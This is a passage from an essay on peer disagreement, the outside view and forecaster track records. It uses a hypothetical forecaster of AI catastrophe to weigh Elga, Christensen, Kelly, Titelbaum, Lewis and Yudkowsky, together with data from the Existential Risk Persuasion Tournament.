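In Elga's main argument, you and a friend watch a long series of close horse races, and nobody tells you the results. You think your friend is as good a judge as you are. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would then be convinced that you are the better judge without having checked a single result, which is absurd.

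People who forecast a catastrophe are especially likely to make this mistake, because they may wait decades to find out whether they were right. If Anne counts each person who rejects H as wrong, she will come to think she is unusually perceptive, with no evidence except that people disagree with her.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asks what would entitle someone to favour her own side in a disagreement. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now find the two answers about equally likely. The first friend can't argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43. She needs a reason independent of the disputed calculation, such as the other friend having drunk more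 wine.

So Anne can't dismiss Bob by pointing to how strong the case for H is, though she could point to a difference in how long they have studied it.

Feeling very sure isn't enough either. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which you add three numbers printed on a ticket to find out whether it has won. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and conclude that it lost, as you were already almost certain it would. She adds them up and says it won. If she isn't joking, you should become much less confident, because she is no more likely than you to have added wrongly.

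If the friend at the restaurant says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you can ignore her answer. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't done it. Anne may think that some objections to H fail in an equally simple way. But many critics of AI forecasts think the forecasts are absurd, and Elga adds that if your friend finds your answer as insane as you find hers, and each of you has turned out to be wrong about half the time in such disagreements, you are equals again.

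Critics usually object that conciliation would leave people with no convictions, since intelligent people disagree about almost everything important. Elga replies that we seldom regard our opponents as peers on such questions. He describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether ethics is based on rights. Each thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, so neither expects the other to be as reliable about abortion.

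Anne can say the same if Bob also disagrees with her about how general intelligence is and how fast technology can change, but this supports her less than it seems to. Elga thinks that if Anne sets aside all of those questions together, there may be no fact about how reliable she would expect Bob to be. The equal weight view then doesn't require her to move towards him, but it gives her no independent reason to think she is right, and Bob can use the same reasoning to avoid moving towards her.

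His reply also implies that Anne should listen most to people who share her outlook but give H a lower probability. Geoffrey Irving, who wants AI development paused, gives about 50% on a similar forecast. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study gave 20%. Anne can't explain those numbers by saying these people don't take AI seriously.

Conciliation also faces an objection when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does must become less confident in it. Elga answers that the view should not apply to itself. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, the response to conciliation since those early papers has been largely negative.

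### Giving weight to the evidence as well

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose your forecast is 80%, a peer's is 20%, and the evidence you share supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, you should both move to 50%, so your peer has to move as far as you do despite having read the evidence correctly.

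In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. After talking, they average their estimates to 80%. Under the equal weight view, 80% is then the reasonable credence for both. This should worry Anne if most of the people she discusses H with are already alarmed, because they could talk one another into a confident consensus that the evidence doesn't support.

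Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, which says that what Anne should believe depends on both the original evidence and how other people have responded to it. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study, then shows the proof to colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though her proof is sound, because she can't be certain that she hasn't made a mistake. But she doesn't have to give up her belief as soon as one colleague disagrees, since a real proof is extremely strong evidence.

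This means Anne may stay closer to 80% than to 10% after meeting one Bob, provided the evidence for H really is strong, though few arguments about the future of AI are as secure as a mathematical proof. She also can't ignore Bob. If 80% is her credence after allowing for his disagreement, the evidence alone must support a higher one.

As more people give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, but only if people reached them independently. Suppose everyone's verdict on H is right 70% of the time and the starting credence in H is 50%. If Anne accepts H and ten people independently reject it, the combined verdicts support a credence of about one in 2,000. If the ten all copied one person, there are only two independent verdicts, which cancel out and leave the credence at 50%.

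Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. They can't all have reached their views independently. Anne could reasonably say that many sceptics about H picked up their scepticism from each other. But she would then have to apply the same reasoning to the people who agree with her, and many of them learned the argument from the same few writers.

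*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* rejects Kelly's criticism and argues that something close to equal weight has to be correct. Kelly's view is also hard for Anne to apply in practice. It lets her rely on the evidence for H only as far as that evidence is actually good, and she has to judge how good it is with the same reasoning that Bob disputes.

### Being right as a reason to stay put

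The older right-reasons view goes further than Kelly's. On this view, if Anne judged the evidence correctly to begin with, she should keep her credence however many people disagree, and they should change theirs.

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, derives this from a principle many philosophers accept, that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that rationality forbids you to believe it. Suppose Anne's evidence requires her to believe H, but experts could make it rational for her to think that the evidence forbids this. She would then be irrational whether she kept her belief in H, which would violate the principle, or dropped it, which would go against her evidence. Titelbaum concludes that evidence can mislead Anne about the world, but can never make it rational for her to be mistaken about what rationality requires, including what her evidence supports.

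Titelbaum accepts that if Greg does a calculation correctly and a thousand mathematicians then tell him he got it wrong, Greg must stick to his answer. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, but he thinks the principle behind it is more secure than the intuition against it. He is willing to allow that the experts might weaken Greg's justification, as long as they can't reverse it.

On this view, Anne can expect informed people to disagree with her until the deadline and still stay at 80%, if the evidence supports that figure. But how could she know that it does? Titelbaum answers that the rule only describes what a person should do if she has judged correctly, and isn't meant as a test of whether she has. That may be a fair defence of a theory of rationality, but Anne still can't tell whether the rule permits her to stay at 80%, and Bob would feel equally entitled to use it.

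Christensen gives an example in which being right may not justify confidence. A doctor calculates a patient's dose, then learns that somebody has given the doctor a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. He has to get the dose checked, even if he is in the other 1%, because he can't reasonably be confident in it. A person who ignores evidence that she has made a mistake is reasoning badly even if she hasn't made one. If she did misjudge the original evidence and then ignores informed disagreement, she has made two errors.

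Titelbaum's argument is also most convincing when the person can work out the correct conclusion, as in arithmetic. It is much less clear that the evidence about AI requires any particular credence, or that Anne could recognise the right one if it did.

### Trusting oneself more than others

Some philosophers think Anne may give her own judgment extra weight even if she can't show that it is better. Ralph Wedgwood argued in 2010 that people are entitled to a special trust in their own intuitions, because these can guide their beliefs directly, while someone else's can guide them only through their beliefs about what that person thinks. David Enoch argued in the same year that nobody can treat herself as just one more instrument, because she has to interpret all the instruments. If Anne believes H and learns that Bob rejects it, she may count this as some evidence that he is less reliable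 on the subject than she had thought.

Christensen replies with an example about two watches. Yours shows 4:10 and your friend's shows 4:20, and both have kept good time for a year. You now have as much reason to distrust your own watch as your friend's. He accepts that Anne has to judge from her own point of view, but from there she can see that she makes mistakes. Elga's argument about the horse races applies here too, since trusting herself a little more in each disagreement would eventually convince her that she is the better judge.

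Extra self-trust also justifies much less resistance to many people than to one. Suppose Anne's forecast is 80%, and she gives it twice the weight of anyone else's. After meeting one peer whose forecast is 10%, she should move to about 57%. After meeting ten such peers who judged independently, she should move to about 22%. To stay at 79% after meeting all ten, she would have to give her own forecast 690 times the weight of each of theirs. Self-trust can explain why two reasonable people keep disagreeing, but it can't justify one person's disagreement with nearly every informed judge.

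The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested a more ambitious explanation. He saw that people who rejected his political and philosophical views knew all the arguments he knew and were at least as good at assessing them. He was inclined to think that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight that the others, for all their merits, lack" (quoted in Christensen).

An insight that Anne can't communicate fits privileged foresight more neatly than any other explanation, because it would explain both why she is right and why Bob stays unpersuaded. It is also the closest to the "oracle-like" status that Cowen complained about. Christensen objects that van Inwagen has no evidence of the insight apart from the disagreement itself, which is equally good evidence that the others have an insight and he lacks it. Anne would need some other sign that she has one. She would have such a sign if she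 were an experienced engineer whose unexplained hunches had often turned out to be right, but not if her only hunch were about H.

### People who have not examined the case

Most people who doubt H are not Anne's peers on the subject, because they have never looked at it closely. Christensen agrees that someone who has more evidence than most people, or has thought more carefully, can often keep her view when they disagree. Privileged foresight is therefore much easier to defend if the people Anne expects to stay doubtful haven't studied the question.

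Suppose Anne expects a fifth of the public to examine the case before the deadline and end up at 80% on average, while everyone else stays at 5%. Average opinion will then be only 20%, and most people will doubt H. But Anne agrees with the informed people and can defer to them completely. This way of keeping her 80% requires the least special confidence in herself. It also commits her to predicting that people who spend time on the arguments will tend to move towards her view, which she can check as she goes.

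Anne has to check this fairly. Agreement among people who have spent years studying AI catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often took up the subject after finding the idea plausible from the start, while people who found it silly soon moved on. A better test is whether sceptics change their minds after examining the case at length. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study hardly changed their views. They were a small group, but Anne most needs to explain why people like them disagree with her.

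The opinions of less informed people still deserve some weight. Christensen compares two opinion polls that have different results and slightly different sample sizes. The pollster with the larger sample has reason to favour her own result, but she should still move considerably towards the other. So Anne can largely discount Bob's opinion if he has read one article, but not if he has read half of what she has. If she discounts uninformed people who reject H, she should equally discount the uninformed majority who tell pollsters that they are afraid of AI.

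### Treating contrary evidence as misleading

Anne could also go wrong by deciding in advance what any disagreement would mean. Saul Kripke described this problem, now called the dogmatism paradox, in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the next year.

Nobody thinks that knowing something gives a person the right to ignore future evidence against it, yet a simple line of reasoning seems to lead to that conclusion. Suppose Anne knows that H is true. Any evidence against H must then be misleading, because it points away from the truth. She can work this out today, and she would rather not be misled, so it seems she should resolve now to ignore all future evidence against H, including the fact that informed people reject it.

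Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Anne may know H today but no longer know it once she has seen strong evidence against it. She would then have no basis for calling that evidence misleading.

Credences make it easier to see where the reasoning fails. Anne is 80% confident in H and doesn't claim to know it. She is about to receive a signal that is right 70% of the time, and she can already say that if it goes against H, it will probably be misleading. If it does go against H, her credence should fall to 63%, which is also the probability that the signal is misleading. She should therefore come down by 17 points even though she still thinks the signal is probably misleading. After a second such signal she should be at 42%, and after a third at 24%. If she dismissed each one because she was at 80% and it was probably wrong, she would still be at 80% after a hundred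 signals.

Kelly describes the same mistake in the case of the mathematician. If she could give no weight to the first colleague who rejects her proof, she could meet the second just as certain as before, dismiss that opinion too, and so on through the whole profession. Anne can avoid this mistake by adding up the disagreement she has met so far instead of answering critics one at a time.

### Explaining disagreement by bias

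The easiest way to dismiss people is to call them biased. Bob may not want to believe in a catastrophe, or he may own shares in AI companies. Explanations like these can be independent of the dispute, as Christensen requires. Everyone knows that parents overrate their children, so you can discount a friend's claim that her son is the best violinist in his school without judging how well he plays. If Bob's income depends on AI, Anne can partly discount his opinion without assuming H.

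But people find bias in others far more easily than in themselves. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked people how subject they and others were to various biases. The others were the average American in one survey, classmates in a seminar in another, and fellow travellers at an airport in the third. In all three, people rated themselves as less biased than the others.

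Pronin and colleagues then tested whether telling people about the problem would correct it. Participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how a bias could have affected those ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In a final study, participants explained their results on a test in ways that flattered themselves. They thought a peer's equally self-flattering explanations were biased, but that their own were not.

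The effect has held up in later work. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that people often report being less susceptible to bias than others are, and that even children do this.

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons, besides the wish to think well of oneself, why people see bias in others more than in themselves. One is that people check themselves for bias by looking inward, although bias mostly works without their noticing. The other is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, which makes anyone who sees it differently look biased. Rogers, Moore and Norton used naive realism to explain why people expect others to come round to their views. When others don't, it also leads people to explain the disagreement as bias.

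So Anne learns little by looking for bias in herself and finding none. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that she is biased about H. If nine in ten biased people and all unbiased people would find nothing when they looked, her finding nothing lowers that chance only to 47%. She would do better to judge herself by the same test she uses on Bob. If his shares count against him, then a career spent warning about AI, or a circle of friends who all believe H, should count against her.

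People who accuse their critics of bias tend to overestimate how much this helps their case, even when the accusation is fair. If bias makes Bob's rejection of H worthless as evidence, Anne can ignore it, but she can't count it in favour of H. If she showed that every critic was biased, she would still have only her own reading of the evidence, with nobody reliable to check it.

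## The outside view of people who claim foresight

Anne can't tell by introspection whether she is biased, but she can check how often other people in her position have been right. Many people before her were sure of a forecast that hardly anyone else accepted. If most of them were wrong, she has a reason to doubt herself that doesn't depend on the details of H.

### Inside and outside views

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long they needed to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more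 than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, use the story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view forecasts from the details of the case, such as the team's plan and its progress so far. Someone who takes the outside view ignores those details and forecasts from how similar cases turned out. These cases are called the reference class, and here they are other teams that tried to write a new course.

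The expert already knew the discouraging figures when he wrote down his estimate, yet it was in the same range as everyone else's. Kahneman and Lovallo think people strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. In a later account for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman adds that any plan can fail in many ways. Most of them are too improbable to anticipate, but in a big project something is likely to go wrong. He also admits that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards because it came from one man's memory.

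Kahneman's team was too optimistic and Anne is a pessimist, but her forecast resembles a plan. It describes a series of steps that end in catastrophe, and events that she hasn't thought of could interrupt them. (They could also cause a catastrophe by some other route.)

### How often a lone forecaster is right

Suppose 1,000 people each claim to foresee something that most others won't accept in time, and 10 of them are right. Anne will object that she is not typical, because she knows the field and has thought carefully. So suppose 80% of the people who are right pass a test of these qualities, as do 10% of the people who are wrong. Then 8 of the 10 who are right pass, and so do 99 of the 990 who are wrong. Only 8 of the 107 people who pass, or about 7.5%, are right.

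The test has a likelihood ratio of 8, so passing it changes the odds that a person is right from 1:99 to 8:99. The table shows the result for other base rates and tests. In every column, 80% of the people who are right pass.

| Share of all claimants who are right | 40% of the wrong pass | 10% of the wrong pass | 1% of the wrong pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1% | 2% | 7.5% | 45% |
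| 5% | 10% | 30% | 81% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 90% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% | 97% |

When few claimants are right, a test's value depends mainly on how many of the wrong ones it excludes. If all 10 people who were right passed the original test, still only 9% of those who passed would be right. If eight of them passed, as before, but half as many of the wrong people did, the figure would be 14%. For Anne to reach 80% from a base rate of 1%, only two of the 990 wrong people could pass along with the eight. She therefore needs to show that few of the people who turned out to be wrong were like her. Showing that she resembles people who turned out to be right doesn't help much, because many of the wrong ones were sincere, clever and well read too.

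Passing several tests could make it likely that Anne is right. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise her chance of being right to 39%, and passing a third would raise it to 84%. But these figures hold only if the tests are independent, and a doctorate, a careful writing style and the respect of other experts tend to go together.

Many people who are wrong can probably pass the test of having an unrefuted argument, though Anne may think it is stricter than any of these. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who doubts that passing it means much and guesses that most Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists sincerely feel that they win their arguments. Each cause has committed advocates who have answered all the common objections, but the people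 who reject it seldom spend years building the case against it. If they did, their arguments might be much stronger. The colleague accepts that this reasoning would also have counted against new scientific theories that later succeeded.

If Anne treats her argument as the test, she can't use it again to raise the 7.5%, because the test was meant to assess her confidence that the argument is sound.

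With a result like 7.5%, Anne would no longer think H was probably true, so she would no longer have privileged foresight. But the result wouldn't give her a reason to stop worrying. Sempere puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% and thinks estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably incorrect, but he still considers the risk important.

### Why famous loners are a misleading sample

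The figure of ten in a thousand is an assumption, and a real one would be hard to find, because people remember the dissenters who were right. Suppose historians write about all 10 who were right and only 10 of the 990 who were wrong. Someone who reads all the histories will conclude that lone forecasters are right half the time. Applying the original test to Anne, they will then think she is 89% likely to be right, when the true figure is 7.5%.

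The stories also tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Scott Alexander examines a popular list of scientists whom their colleagues supposedly ridiculed and who later turned out to be right. According to the list, Svante Arrhenius nearly failed to get his degree because he thought that electrolytes were full of charged atoms. Alexander checked the first ten names and "wasn't too impressed" overall.

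Many people consider Harry Markopolos an ignored prophet because Madoff confessed. But his case doesn't show how likely a warning that officials ignore is to be correct. To estimate that, we would need to know how many equally detailed letters to the SEC accused honest fund managers.

Some correct warnings disappear from the record as well. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the person who gave it can look foolish. This doesn't help Anne much, since she predicts that people won't heed her warning in time.

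### The reference class problem

Anne could accept this arithmetic and still dispute which group she belongs to. She forecasts the end of the world, as many preachers have done. She may also be a specialist warning about her own field, as Leo Szilard was in 1939. And she is one of the people who expected AI to improve quickly when others did not. If the base rate is 0.1% in one of these groups and 30% in another, her probability after the original test is under 1% using the first group and 77% using the second.

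Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is often unclear which frequency to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency, because anyone who wants probabilities to guide their beliefs has to decide which features of a case to take into account.

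Statisticians can reduce the problem when they make many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can check whether about 5% of the drivers it rated at 5% had an accident, then check again among young drivers, city drivers and so on. But according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), such methods can't solve the problem for a single case like Anne's.

Every forecast of human extinction that has come due has failed, but this is weaker evidence against the next such forecast than it seems. Nobody would be around to record a correct one, so anyone who checks the record will find only failures.

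The outside view is still useful. Kahneman's team could have compared itself with other curriculum projects or with other academic committees, and either comparison would probably have made 18 months look optimistic. Anne can check whether several plausible classes give similar answers. She can also choose her classes before looking up how their members did, and let Bob choose one too. If the answers still range from 1% to 77%, the outside view hasn't settled much, and she shouldn't quote only the figure she likes.

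People also use the phrase "outside view" for methods that involve no reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated the pace of AI progress with Ege Erdil, had made this complaint five years earlier in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had heard people use the phrase for, among other things, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and simply feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the good reputation of reference class forecasting gives the other methods undeserved credibility, and he recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method.

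One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a helpful term. Another reader thought the methods on each list did have something in common, since the "outside" ones use patterns and the "inside" ones use mechanisms. But Kokotajlo's advice is useful to Anne whatever she calls the methods. If Bob tells her that people who predict doom are always wrong, she can ask whether he has counted them. If he hasn't, he is offering an analogy or a feeling, and the arithmetic above doesn't apply to it.

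### Yudkowsky on where lone judgment can win

Deferring to other people is one of the methods on Kokotajlo's list. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against making it a general rule in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he uses "modesty" for the view that you can't expect to do something better than it is usually done, because you could just be deluding yourself. He proposes looking at incentives to work out where a society is likely to get things right and where it isn't, rather than claiming to be cleverer than everyone else.

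Share prices are Yudkowsky's main example of a society getting things right. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates to find mispriced shares, pay them well if they succeed, and quickly learn whether they have. Someone who spots a small error can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. So if Yudkowsky thought he could see that a large company's shares were about to jump, he would conclude that he was mistaken.

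Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who knew better couldn't profit, because investors had already allowed for the bad policy when they priced Japanese shares. Such a mistake could last for years, so he didn't think it was arrogant to believe the economics bloggers who pointed it out, such as Scott Sumner.

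He reasoned in a similar way about medicine. His wife had severe seasonal depression, and a small lightbox hadn't helped. He couldn't find a published study of using much more light, but he didn't infer that the idea was bad, because he wasn't confident that medical researchers would have tried it. He spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs. Her symptoms mostly went away that winter, and partly went away the next, when she used fewer lights.

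An explanation based on incentives is independent in the way Christensen requires, because Anne can examine what a group gains by being right without assuming H. But it shows only that a mistake could survive, not that there is one. It is also easy to overuse. Yudkowsky warns in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, that sloppy thinkers "will detect inadequacy every time" they look for it. If Anne can find bad incentives behind any institution that disagrees with her, then wrong dissenters can find them as easily as right ones, and finding them doesn't raise her chance of being right above the base rate.

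Unlike Anne, Yudkowsky could also try the light bulbs cheaply and see the result within months, so he risked very little by trusting himself.

### Lewis's defence of modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues for something close to the view that Yudkowsky attacks. Gregory Lewis thinks that on nearly every question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one equally capable person, and believe roughly what an idealised consensus of experts would. His argument from symmetry is much like the one for the equal weight view, but he spends more time on people who think they have found an exception.

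Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Ideology may bias economists, but it may bias amateurs too, and the economists still know more. Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them more reliable than amateurs. A drug company wants studies that favour its product, but these are easier to get if the drug works. And if one group of experts is worthless, another group may still know more than you. So if Anne thinks that money has corrupted the judgment of researchers at AI companies, she still has to compare herself with academics and forecasters who have studied H and own no shares.

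Some people think they have an argument that the experts haven't heard. Lewis advises them to publish it and judge its strength by how much the experts change their minds. Until then, they should adopt the credence they expect the experts would have after hearing the argument, with some allowance for being too fond of their own ideas. Anne fails this test by her own account, because she predicts that well-informed people will still doubt H after hearing her best arguments.

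Lewis relays Pablo Stafforini's suggestion for settling such questions early. A dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's case. If the expert's view moves significantly towards the dissenter's, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the dissenter does. Anne and Bob could do this long before the deadline.

Even the best-regarded dissenters don't impress Lewis much. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. Some of these dissenters may also be lucky rather than skilled. If 1,000 people each make three independent forecasts that have a 10% chance of coming true, about 28 of them will get at least two right.

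Modesty has drawbacks too, and some of them are worse when there is a deadline. Someone who waits for experts to absorb a new argument will accept a good one later than someone who judges it immediately. Lewis replies that modest people also avoid joining mistaken causes, which he thinks are more common. But a forecaster could accept this claim about averages and still think that a warning about extinction deserves a faster response than most.

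It can also be unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Lewis suggests asking whether the groups had talked to each other and which one had changed its mind, or what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments sided with the physicists. He concedes that by this stage the modest person is doing much of what judging the question directly would require. The problem is just as bad for H. A modest reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study would arrive at 20% by deferring to the concerned group and 0.12% by deferring to the sceptics.

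Lewis also worries that if everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. His solution is to keep two numbers, one for how the evidence looks to you and another for what you believe after allowing for everyone else's opinion. The first is more useful to announce. Suppose the evidence looks like 80% to Anne and 40% to both Bob and Carol. The average is 53%. If Bob has already moved halfway to Anne and announces only his new figure of 60%, Carol will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, because she will have counted Anne's opinion one and a half times.

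If Anne keeps two numbers, she could argue publicly for 80%, look for better evidence and hope to persuade people, while privately believing something much lower. She might then do everything a person with privileged foresight would do, without claiming to have any.

### The Bank of Japan as a test case

Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree less about the Bank of Japan than one might expect, because many critics of the bank's governors were experts too. Yudkowsky notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the policy, that economists including Ben Bernanke had written about such mistakes, and that earlier Japanese governments had pressed the bank to create more money. A modest person who considered the whole profession would not have sided firmly with the bank. Yudkowsky was choosing between two groups of experts, which is much easier than outdoing both.

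Sumner, whose blog helped to convince him, is himself modest in Lewis's sense. Lewis quotes Sumner as saying that economists like him should pursue their own view of the truth, but should carry out the consensus policy if they became dictators. Sumner adds that, from far enough away, there is no objective reason to prefer his view to a rival's, such as Paul Krugman's.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reported that the economy immediately grew by 2.3% after shrinking, and treated this as confirmation of his view. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that, apart from the Great Recession, Japan's output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend afterwards. The bank had also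 promised 2% inflation, but there was no sustained rise in prices until 2022.

Barnett doesn't conclude that the bank was wrong to create money. Growth in Japan's working-age population had slowed sharply, so the policy could have helped even though economic growth stayed steady. The bank also missed its inflation target, which could mean that it never did enough to test the critics' advice. Yudkowsky may have been right about the policy, but the growth figures he offered as proof don't show it. This is a warning for Anne about marking her own work, because Yudkowsky misread the result of an example he had picked himself and even called cherry-picked.

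Another reason the example supports Anne less than it first seems to is that investors, politicians and prominent economists already believed the policy was bad, and one committee didn't act on that belief. So the case may support a forecaster who expects institutions not to act on what informed people know, but it doesn't support one who expects informed people not to believe her.

Yudkowsky's remarks about his own field are closer to Anne's situation. Before 2015, he writes, people put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it with human interests. He didn't think this neglect showed that there was no useful work to do. Lewis accepts that such gaps exist and that somebody can quickly become a leading expert in one, but he would still have them ask whether a crowd of equally reasonable people would agree with their conclusions. In 2014 Anne could have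 said that hardly anyone had examined the question. By 2026 thousands of researchers had answered surveys about it, and many people had studied it for years, so she could no longer explain most of the disagreement by saying that others hadn't examined the question.

### Williams's default scepticism

Dan Williams, who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, applied an outside view of the world to AI forecasts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). He considers the belief that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, quickly far surpass people, and transform the world very shortly afterwards. He is sceptical, partly because he thinks "crazy things rarely happen" and that this should set our expectations before we look at the specific evidence.

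By Kokotajlo's standards, this is a prior and not a reference class forecast, since Williams doesn't count cases. It is still a reasonable starting point, because in nearly every period of a few years, no transformation on this scale has happened. But Bob should then update on the evidence. If he gave such a transformation a 1% chance in 2022, and thinks the progress since then was 20 times as likely if the transformation was coming as if it wasn't, he should now give it about a 17% chance.

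Williams takes that progress seriously, noting that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. That same week, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Williams also thinks that the people he affectionately calls crazy have predicted what AI can do better than many of their critics have. He concludes that they are right about the direction of AI, and that the best sceptical arguments concern only its speed and scale. He adds that none of those arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the crazy people might be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

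This concession helps Anne with the part of her forecast about what AI will be able to do, because she can now place herself in a class of people who did well after others dismissed them. But H is a claim about what powerful AI would do to us, and people who were right about the technology could be wrong about the danger. It is also much easier to be right about a direction than about a date.

Anne's expectations about Bob depend on the speed of change, which Williams disputes. Slower change would give Bob more warning signs before the deadline. Williams is the kind of well-informed sceptic whom Anne expects to stay unpersuaded, yet he came to accept much of what worried people had said about AI's progress because he could see it happening.

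## Track records and other tests of who sees further

Dan Williams thinks that the people he calls crazy have predicted AI's capabilities better than many of their critics have. Anne may want to count their record as some support for H. To do so, she needs evidence about her judgment that doesn't depend on H, and the obvious source is her record on other questions.

An onlooker can use Bayes' rule to judge which of two forecasters is the better guide. If Anne gave 60% to something that happened and Bob gave it 40%, the odds that she is the better guide are multiplied by 1.5. If the onlooker starts at even odds, the questions are independent, and Anne's probabilities are correct, it would take about 36 such questions to become 95% sure of her. If Anne says 80% and Bob says 20%, about four questions are enough. So an onlooker can tell two forecasters apart quickly from their records, but only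 if they disagree about things that will soon be settled. Two people can disagree about whether AI will kill everyone and still make much the same forecasts for next year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two years before its study of disagreement about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). From June to October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats to humanity. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 experts on such threats and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions.

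The tournament had four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A participant with a good argument for H therefore had a reason to share it and four months to do so, and the other participants had a reason to listen.

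The two groups' typical forecasts were far apart. The last row comes from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. This gives some support to Anne's fourth claim, that Bob will still doubt H at the deadline, since even willing and well-informed people can hear each other's best arguments for months without changing their minds much. But the participants were exchanging arguments and saw little new evidence in those four months. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.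 We can therefore infer little from this result about how Bob would respond if evidence for H mounted. The result also gives no reassurance to someone whose forecast is 80%, who would have had to persuade the experts as well as the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues think the deadlock would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range.

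Anne can explain that pattern differently. If the danger comes from AI much more capable than today's, someone who believes H should expect the next few years to look ordinary, so her short-range forecasts should resemble everyone else's. Both explanations predict the pattern, so it is weak evidence of bias. But Anne still has a practical problem, because if the people most worried about AI make unremarkable short-range forecasts, they can't build a track record that sets them apart.

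Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 now, the institute also looked at how well people predicted one another's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this as "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that people who did well at it also tended to be accurate on short-range questions, but that it is unclear whether it indicates accuracy on long-range ones. The strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk, though one might expect someone with privileged foresight to know how little others worry.

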